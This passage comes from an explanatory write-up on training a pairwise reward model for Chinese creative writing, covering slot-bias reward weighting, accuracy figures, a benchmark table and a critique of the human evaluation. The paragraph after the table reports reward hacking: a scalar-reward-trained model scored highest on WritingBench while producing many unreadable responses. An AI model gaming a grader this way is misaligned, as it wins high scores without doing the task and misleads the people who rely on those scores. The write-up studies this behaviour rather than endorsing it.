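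They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct choices, again showing each pair in both orders. To discourage a preference for either slot, they scaled the reward according to how often the model chose each slot in the batch. If the model picks the first response in 60 of 100 comparisons, the reward is 0.8 times the usual amount for correctly choosing the first response and 1.2 times for correctly choosing the second.

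The average share of first-slot choices moved towards 50% even without this weighting. The weighting made the share vary less between batches. However, as with DeepSeek-V3 in PRIMEAPE, a judge can choose each slot equally often and still give verdicts that change with the order.

On two sets of Chinese writing comparisons, with 1,036 and 831 pairs, the finished pairwise model chose the preferred response 57.5% and 54.8% of the time. A scalar reward model did so 64.7% and 62.8% of the time, but it had trained on about 200,000 pairs, compared with about 10,000 for the pairwise model. Despite its lower accuracy, the pairwise model produced better results on the developers' own writing test.

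| Starting model | Training signal | In-house test | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B-Base | None | 1.23 | 6.89 |
| Qwen3-32B-Base | Scalar reward | 2.83 | 8.87 |
| Qwen3-32B-Base | Pairwise comparisons | 3.84 | 8.29 |
| Fine-tuned writing model | None | 3.31 | 8.56 |
| Fine-tuned writing model | Scalar reward | 3.69 | 8.77 |
| Fine-tuned writing model | Pairwise comparisons | 3.93 | 8.68 |

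The public WritingBench test gave the opposite order. Many responses from the model that scored 8.87 had become unreadable, so Jia and colleagues attribute its score to reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the task well. The explanation is less obvious for the fine-tuned models, where the scalar version also scored slightly higher. The in-house scores come from another scalar reward model, although the developers report that it agrees closely with people.

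Human evaluators compared the two fine-tuned models on 166 requests. They preferred the pairwise-trained model on 28, the scalar-trained model on 18, and neither on 120. Chance alone would produce a margin this large nearly one time in five. The two models were also trained with different algorithms, and only the pairwise reward model wrote a critique before scoring. A fair test would give both reward models the same data, let both write critiques, and use each to train the same language model with the same algorithm.
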